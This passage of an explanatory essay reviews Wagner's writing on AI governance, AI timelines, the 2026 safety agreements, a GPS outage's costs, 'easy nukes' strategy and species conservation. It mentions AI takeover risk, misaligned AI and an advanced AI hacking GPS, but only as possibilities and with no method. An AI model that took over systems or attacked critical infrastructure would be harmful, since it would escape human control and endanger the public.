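Plan B is global coordination, usually to gain more time for alignment research. Wagner cites an essay that took Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a model for activists who want to slow AGI research at technology companies. The example fits his purpose badly, because Israel used sabotage and force against a weaker country, while the Delhi Accords need countries of equal standing to consent. His own contribution is to put better governance before Plan B, because governments that can recognise a danger and carry out large projects are more likely to agree on limits and enforce them. He wants governance work and technical research to go on at the same time, with different people doing each.

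He warns that better governance takes so long that it might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030, and that someone still has to solve alignment. He writes that the odds might be against the researchers even in the cooperative world he invented, and he asks readers not to treat any of the contest entries as a sign that things will be fine. After becoming a finalist, he returned to the discussion of the rules and admitted that his own story makes the spread of new institutions look effortless, when he considers it a longshot that would take hard work from many people.

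A longer comment in the same discussion is almost certainly his, because it shares a distinctive phrase with his essay. In it he defended writing about unlikely successes. He was "mostly expecting paperclips" if AGI arrived then, a reference to the stock joke about a misaligned AI that converts the world into something worthless. But he argued that every ambitious startup began with a plan that was improbable and too specific, and that such a plan can still give people a target. This is a reasonable defence of the genre, and it means the story should be judged by whether each step could follow from the one before.

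### Does competition spread good government?

In the story, places copy reforms because they want faster growth, which would favour institutions that raise growth whether or not they handle risk well. Suppose one province uses prediction markets to approve factories faster, and another uses them to identify and stop dangerous AI research. Investors and rival governments have an obvious reason to copy the first province. The second bears the losses from its caution, while everyone else shares the benefit. Wagner partly acknowledges this in the plot, where the governments of the 2030s are better run than before but still rush into AI without solving alignment.

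The people in charge would also have to give up power. Congress would let traders approve laws, and China's leaders would let provinces set their own policies. They might accept this if the gains were large and clearly due to the new institutions, but growth has many causes and can take years to show. In Britain, little changed even though prediction markets were legal and had a senior champion. Competition seems more likely to spread cheap administrative software than futarchy.

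### Would rivals who saw the danger agree?

Wagner expects the superpowers to cooperate because the future will be too strange for anyone to tell who has won. He compares their position to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. The idea came up again when he and Oatley discussed the story on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in September 2023.

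Better forecasting could undermine this, however. A prediction market accurate enough to show the danger of misaligned AI could also show which country was ahead, and that country would then know it was giving up more than its rival.

Even evenly matched countries that believe the same forecast may not keep a treaty. Suppose each values being first to a safe superintelligence at 100, a shared one at 50, and coming second or a disaster at 0. A joint project fails 10% of the time, so it is worth 45 to each country. Racing ends in disaster 40% of the time. If both race with equal chances, each can expect 30, so both prefer the joint project. But a country that races in secret while the other keeps the treaty can expect 60, so each has a reason to cheat and knows that the other does too.

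If the chance of disaster from racing is 60%, the cheater can expect only 40 and does better to keep the treaty. Keeping it becomes the better choice once the chance passes 55%. A credible forecast could therefore produce agreement in some cases, which is the best argument for this step in Wagner's chain. But Vaintrob's point about bets on extinction implies that markets are badly suited to making this forecast. Even at 60%, a country that expects the other to cheat does better to race, since racing is worth 20 to it and keeping the treaty is worth nothing.

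The controls on chips and supercomputers therefore matter more than the forecasts, because inspectors could use them to detect a secret race. Wagner's comparison with uranium is apt in that advanced chips also come from a few large factories that are hard to hide. But unlike uranium, the same chips can do more as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller facilities.

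### Sixteen years

In the story, sixteen years pass between the first Chinese experiments and the Accords. Some forecasts from November 2026 leave much less time. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

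Erdil's median is the year of the Delhi Accords, but a sixteen-year process that began in late 2026 would end in late 2042, which by Erdil's estimate would more likely than not be too late. On Patel's forecast, the reforms would be about a quarter complete when AI matched the experts. Wagner had already said that his strategy would not help by 2030.

He could reply that people should also prepare for slower futures, because those are the ones in which this kind of work can make a difference. This justifies having some people work on institutions, as he proposes. Making institutional reform the main response to AI is much harder to justify, and anyone who shares Patel's view would do better to look for limits that existing governments could adopt quickly.

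### The alarm and agreements of 2026

Public alarm came twelve years earlier than in the story, and without a military crisis. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In his comment on the spread of concern, posted sometime after April 2026, Wagner mentioned many recent front-page headlines in *The New York Times*.

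He described a preference cascade in which each prominent person who speaks up makes the subject more respectable and brings it to more of the public. He thought this could help predict which well-known people and organisations would speak up next, and when opposition might stop the spread. This account of how concern grows is plausible, but in his fiction governments already have the institutions to turn concern into policy.

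The agreements of 2026 show what governments could manage without them. In September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

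Both agreements are far milder than the Delhi Accords and leave the companies separate and privately owned. This roughly fits Wagner's pessimism about present institutions. But the White House Accord reached the stage of audits and deadlines within about two months, which suggests that modest measures are possible without a new system of government.

### Careers and the "permanent underclass"

Wagner's views on how individuals should respond to AI come mostly from comments, some of which may predate the story. He posted them on an unknown date under *Biblical advice for people with short AI timelines* (2021), the post about early Christians that he had answered with historical bets that paid off. The post passes on St Paul's advice to keep working. Wagner argued that leaving a job for an ambitious goal is often less risky than it seems if a person is talented and plans ahead. He recommended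 saving heavily, perhaps half of one's income, to be free to change course. He also admitted that his own life felt rather cautious.

Another commenter had left Google for a cryptocurrency startup while believing crypto had less than a 20% chance of booming, and considered this a comfortable risk. It probably was for someone who could easily find another job in technology, but the advice is much less useful to people who can't save half their pay. Wagner saw some sense in a different reading of Paul, that more people should promote a cause from within their existing careers instead of looking for jobs at effective altruist organisations.

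He has less patience with the fear of a "permanent underclass", the idea that anyone who hasn't secured wealth before AI takes over most work will be poor for good. The idea is familiar enough in Silicon Valley that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, began an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun by discussing how to escape it. In 2026, some time after April, Wagner warned new university students that if they failed to graduate within four years they would become "Permanent Underclassmen", a pun on the American word for first- and second-year students. He then said he thought the original idea was dumb and referred readers to an essay on Scott Alexander's blog for his reasons. Yet the prosperity in his own story depends on a treaty that caps inequality, so he apparently did not expect AI's benefits to spread widely without deliberate political choices.

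## His essays on large disasters

Under the Delhi Accords in Wagner's story, governments secure any system that a hostile AI might exploit. Satellite navigation is a real example, and Wagner learned about it as an early employee of Xona, which is building a rival to GPS. In 2026 he published an EA Forum essay, *How bad would it be if GPS satellites were shot down?* He concluded that losing GPS would not be an existential risk but would be a huge disaster, which he expected to be at least as bad as Covid-19. Xona could gain from worries about GPS, so his figures are worth checking, though he discloses the connection and leaves Xona's plans out of his estimate.

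### GPS as a clock

GPS consists of about thirty American satellites that carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. Signals from more distant satellites take longer to arrive, so a receiver can calculate its position by comparing several signals. With four signals, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own cheap clock, so it gets the correct time as well as its position. O'Connor and Gallaher (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, put the accuracy of that time at about ten billionths of a second.

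Phone networks use GPS so that they don't need an atomic clock on every mast. Neighbouring masts often share frequencies and avoid interfering with each other by transmitting in agreed time slots. If they lose GPS, their own clocks keep good time for a while, then drift apart until the transmissions overlap.

Power companies use GPS time to compare measurements from distant parts of the grid. American current alternates 60 times a second, so a clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second shifts a reading by about 22 degrees of the cycle, which could look like a fault. Generators don't need GPS to run. Engineers mostly use it to trace faults and work out afterwards what went wrong.

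### What could bring the system down

Wagner considers three possible causes. A great power might attack or jam the satellites at the start of a war, because its enemy's armed forces rely on them. An advanced AI might hack the system, by itself or on behalf of a government. Wagner thinks hacking has become more plausible since Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found many previously unknown flaws in important software. A hack would also be harder to trace than a missile, and countries without a space programme could carry one out.

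He says that Russia can apparently already jam GPS from orbit across a continent, though the evidence is more tentative. Ars Technica's *Tests suggest Russian satellites can jam GPS on a continental scale* (2026) reports that researchers traced interference across Europe to Russian satellites, but the bursts lasted only seconds and may not have been deliberate.

The third possibility is a huge solar storm, but Wagner doubts that it would destroy the system. GPS satellites spend decades in intense radiation, and their designers meant them to keep working through a nuclear war. A storm like the Carrington event of 1859, the usual benchmark, would probably interrupt the signals for several days and might disable a few satellites. By his figures, a storm at least that strong comes about once in 100 years and one twice as strong once in 500, and the sun can't produce one much more than four times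 as strong. The studies he cites on satellite damage cover a storm of Carrington size, so they don't establish that GPS would survive the strongest possible storm.

### What would stop working

Wagner relies on two studies for his account of the damage. O'Connor and Gallaher's study for NIST, the American standards agency, covers a 30-day outage. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) covers a seven-day loss of all GNSS (satellite navigation systems such as GPS) in Britain.

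| Service | What Wagner expects | O'Connor and Gallaher, US, 30 days | Flytkjær and Sabri, UK, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Network collapses over a few days, but wifi still works | Slow decline; $9.8 billion | No loss |
| Ports | All large ports come to a standstill | Some stop at first, then gradually recover; $6.7 billion | £1.3 billion |
| Emergency services | Slower responses, with perhaps 3% of calls dropped | Not counted | £3.5 billion |
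| Roads | Gridlock in cities, at least initially | Commercial fleets only; $4.1 billion | £1.7 billion |
| Farming | Less efficient, but farmers can still plant | Up to about $15 billion extra in planting season | £224 million |
| Power grid | More fragile, but probably keeps running | $0.3 billion | No figure |
| Financial markets | Carry on with backup clocks | No substantial loss | No loss |
| Airlines | Almost unaffected | Not counted | £4 million for all aviation |

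Wagner is more pessimistic than his sources about phones and ports. He quotes the American study, in which one expert expected wireless networks to fail completely after about two weeks, while several others thought voice calls and texts would survive the month. Neither view supports a collapse within days. A commenter asked why ports would need GPS to unload ships at all. Flytkjær and Sabri say that automatic cranes depend on it and have no backup.

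Stock exchanges are well prepared because regulations require accurate timestamps and large traders already own good clocks. Elsewhere, the company that would pay for a backup often bears only a small part of the damage from a failure. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of this market failure among users of precise time, which suggests that governments would have to require backups or pay for them.

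### The cost per day

O'Connor and Gallaher estimate a loss of $30.3 billion over 30 days, or about $1 billion a day. They count losses in selected parts of the private sector, assume that every country's navigation satellites fail together, and advise treating the result as a rough order of magnitude. An outage in planting season could raise the total to $45 billion, according to RTI International's *New Report Reveals Economic Benefits of Private Sector Use of GPS*.

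The British estimate is £7.64 billion over seven days, or £1.09 billion a day, for a much smaller country. It includes the harm from delayed ambulances and the time ordinary drivers lose in traffic. Much of this would never appear in GDP. According to GeoConnexion's *Loss of GNSS services could cost UK £1bn daily, says new report*, only £1.7 billion of the £5.2 billion loss in the study's 2017 edition was lost output, and the other £3.5 billion was lost benefits to users.

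Wagner multiplies the British figure by five for America's larger population, or by 7.5 for its larger economy, and gets $7.5 billion to $11 billion a day. The arithmetic is correct at the 2021 exchange rate of about $1.38 to the pound. The lower figure is probably better, since emergency calls and car journeys depend more on a country's population than on its GDP.

He thinks these welfare losses are the main reason the British estimate is so much higher, and the study's tables support this. Emergency services and road navigation make up 67% of the British loss, and the American total includes neither ambulances nor ordinary drivers. Without those two categories, the scaled British figure falls to between $2.5 and $3.7 billion a day. Some of the remaining gap comes from disagreement over the same losses. The British study estimates that surveyors would lose £75 million a day, while the American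 study estimates $11 million for a far bigger country. Wagner is slightly wrong to say that the American study counts only benefits to businesses, because $3.3 billion of its total comes from recreational boating.

To bring the American figure up to 2021, Wagner suggests adding 11% for inflation and between 6% and 102% for growing dependence on GPS. That gives $1.2 to $2.3 billion a day. He settles on $2 to $5 billion, between this and the British figure. The range is a sensible compromise between a study that omits ambulances and one that covers too short a period to include a failing phone network, though it doesn't come from a formula.

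He then doubles the range to $4 to $10 billion for 2026, on the grounds that the economy's dependence on GPS may have doubled again. This step is weaker, because between the two editions of the British study, the yearly benefits of satellite navigation rose by 102% while the daily cost of losing it rose by only 6%. Greater use added £1,174 million to the seven-day loss, but better backups removed £1,171 million. About a fifth of the growth in benefits came from insurers tracking how their customers drive, for which the study gives no outage cost.

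Wagner was suspicious of the 6% rise because the study implies that drivers would cope better in 2021 than in 2017. Flytkjær and Sabri explain that more drivers now navigate by smartphone, which can also find its position from wifi hotspots and phone masts. As a result, the daily loss from road navigation fell by about 40%. Wagner's suspicion makes more sense for a long outage, since phones would lose part of this backup if the masts failed. Still, another 6% rise would put the 2026 loss at only $2.1 to $5.3 billion a day before inflation.

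Near the start of the essay he suggests an even larger loss, perhaps 15% of the GDP of all rich countries. For an American economy of about $32 trillion, that is $13 billion a day, while his final range is 5% to 11% of GDP. He seems to get the 15% by taking the benefit of GPS, which he puts at 2% to 3% of GDP in 2026, and multiplying it by five to ten, because he thinks a sudden loss would cost that many times the benefit. The multiplier is very uncertain. A day's outage costs 1.2 times a day's normal benefit in the American study and 29 times that benefit in the British one. A high multiplier also can't apply for a whole year, because it reflects the confusion of people who haven't had time to adapt.

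### The comparison with Covid-19

Wagner estimates that Covid-19 cost the United States $1.8 trillion in its first year, or about $5 billion a day. One third of this is the value of lost life, which he calculates from 750,000 deaths, eight years of healthy life lost per death, and $100,000 per year of life. Using $200,000 per year instead would raise the total to $2.4 trillion, or $6.6 billion a day. He also leaves out things that are hard to price, such as loneliness and closed schools, so he treats $5 billion a day as a minimum.

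The comparison with Covid-19 is reasonable for daily costs, which are similar, but for total costs it applies only to a major war. At Wagner's 2026 rates, a GPS outage would have to last between six and fifteen months to cost $1.8 trillion. He expects an outage from a solar storm or mild cyberattack to last days. Only the destruction of the satellites in a war would cause one that long, because replacing them would take years, and by then people would have found ways around many of the problems.

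### Would an attacker gain much?

One commenter thought an attack on the satellites would make little military sense. Armed forces already face jamming in combat and have other ways to navigate, so the attack would mostly hurt civilians, including the attacker's own and those in neutral countries. It would probably happen only as a great-power war escalated, when shipping would already have collapsed. If so, some of the losses in Wagner's estimate would happen even without the attack.

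Wagner agreed that only an all-or-nothing conflict would make such an attack likely. He replied that the military backups are imperfect and that many drones and guided bombs rely entirely on GPS. The commenter accepted this but still saw no decisive advantage, since Ukrainian troops have worked around local jamming for years and an attack would also disrupt Russia's own logistics.

The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* supports Wagner's point about the backups. Russian jamming has made Western-supplied munitions less precise since 2022, and American doctrine and procurement for autonomous systems have not adapted. This doesn't answer the commenter's point about advantage, because both sides would lose accuracy. Wagner promised a second part on the military side and on ways to protect against an outage, but he does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Without it,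 his claim that GPS is a tempting early target lacks its main argument.

### Nuclear weapons that anyone could build

Wagner had already imagined a much more violent world in *Nuclear Strategy in a Semi-Vulnerable World*. The essay starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Civilisation probably could not have survived without extreme surveillance and some form of world government.

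In Wagner's slightly easier version of the problem, the world learns in 1950 that a bomb needs only ordinary uranium, without the difficult enrichment that limits real nuclear weapons to a few countries. Governments could still guard the uranium mines and ban nuclear power, but any determined country could get a bomb. Long-range bombers and missiles would then be scarcer than the bombs themselves. Poor countries would have no secure way to retaliate after an attack, so each side in a crisis would be tempted to strike first. Some countries would smuggle bombs into enemy ports, and trade would shrink as countries closed their borders.

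He describes a range of outcomes, from a single world government to a fragmented world with frequent nuclear civil wars. He thinks the most likely outcome, and perhaps the best, is a handful of empires that police their own regions, with Britain and France keeping their colonies much longer than they did. This world would be repressive, and some bombs would still go off. How much control is worth having depends on whether nuclear wars spread. If a small war tends to draw in the superpowers, strict policing could save civilisation, but if other countries can stay out, the policing may do more harm than the wars. Wagner says he doesn't know which is true.

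In a later LessWrong comment, Wagner suggested slowing AI with the kinds of measures that would be needed against easy nukes. In the essay, however, he warned that the comparison has limits, because governments can contain bombs by suppressing them, while suppressing AI only buys time for researchers to make it safe. He doubted that any existing government was competent enough to manage this, so he proposed decentralising and letting places experiment with new institutions, partly because a wider spread of outcomes might include a good one.

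That advice suits charter cities, whose failures stay local, but not AI projects if a single failure could kill everyone. If ten independent projects each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Wagner recognizes this problem and ends by asking how the world could keep competition between governments while banning dangerous research. His contest scenario from a year later combines the two through local experiments and the Delhi Accords.

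### Can markets price the end of the world?

*X-Risk, Anthropics, & Peter Thiel's Investment Thesis* is about a 2008 essay by Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel argued, as Vaintrob did about extinction, that markets ignore the risk of the financial system ending because nobody could collect on a bet that it will. In his example, civilisation has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and a share will be worth $100 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The share should cost $10, but investors might pay far more because it is worth $100 in every future where they survive to check their accounts.

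Thiel's advice was to imagine what must go right for the world to avoid disaster, and invest in that. Wagner finds the exercise useful but thinks altruists need something different. Thiel counts any end to capitalism as an apocalypse, even a peaceful one, while effective altruists worry most about extinction. Altruists who want to spend their money on preventing dangers would also have little use for it in a future without them. Wagner suggests they might do better to bet on near misses such as Covid-19, after which their money could still help.

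Thiel's example has a problem that Wagner doesn't raise, which is that investors can also spend their money now. Someone who pays $90 for that share gives up $90 of spending today for a 10% chance of $100, which is a bad deal even if nobody would survive the collapse. People who fear a collapse should therefore save less, which should push up interest rates. If savers want a 2% return and expect a 10% chance of collapse within the year, they need to be offered about 13%. Interest rates can therefore reflect the danger without anyone collecting on a bet.

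Wagner also hoped to detect hidden risk by comparing market prices with expert forecasts. Suppose experts give an 80% chance that someone will build powerful AI, and a 25% chance that it will be safe if built. Wagner would multiply the two and expect a market on whether AI companies succeed to stand at 20%. But if investors ignore every future in which they die, as Thiel supposes, they consider only safe AI and no AI, which each have a 20% chance, so the price should be 50%. The gap between 80% and 50% would still be a warning, but it would be half the size Wagner expected, and ordinary disagreement about AI could easily hide it.

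Thiel has since become hostile to the movement that Wagner wanted to advise. According to *EA as Antichrist*, an EA Forum summary of his views, he thinks the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and he has described this figure as an effective altruist.

### Saving species

Wagner thinks conservationists also plan for too predictable a future. In the Forum comment where he imagined AI doubling the economy's footprint every few years, he listed nuclear war and "mirror bacteria" among the dangers they overlook. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms engineered from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. He added that many conservation programmes could not even survive a recession that cut their funding for a few years.

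He would like to freeze tissue, eggs, sperm and embryos from threatened species, because a DNA sequence alone may not be enough to bring an animal back. A revived species may also need a living relative to carry the embryo, as an elephant might for a mammoth. For insects, he suggests a mostly automated zoo in a bunker. If AI makes capital abundant and land scarce, sensors and software could closely manage small, dense forests, keeping many species alive with less animal suffering.

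Some of this is less unusual than he implies. Wagner complained that many seed banks neglect wild plants, but Britain's Millennium Seed Bank holds seeds from more than 40,000 species in a disaster-proof vault, according to The Biologist's *Biodiversity on ice*. The same article describes the Frozen Zoo, a collection of animal cells that dates from 1975. Scientists have also proposed a vault on the moon as insurance against war and climate change, according to Environmental Health News' *Scientists suggest storing Earth's biodiversity on the moon*. Its samples would stay cold unattended, an advantage over Wagner's insect bunker, which would need power, food and repairs throughout the disaster.

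Wagner's wife works on frozen collections, among other things, through the EcoResilience Initiative, a small volunteer group that had no funding when he described it. Another Forum user agreed that such collections deserve more money but warned that many conservationists oppose reviving extinct species. The user thought it would be easier to persuade them to invest in lab-grown meat.
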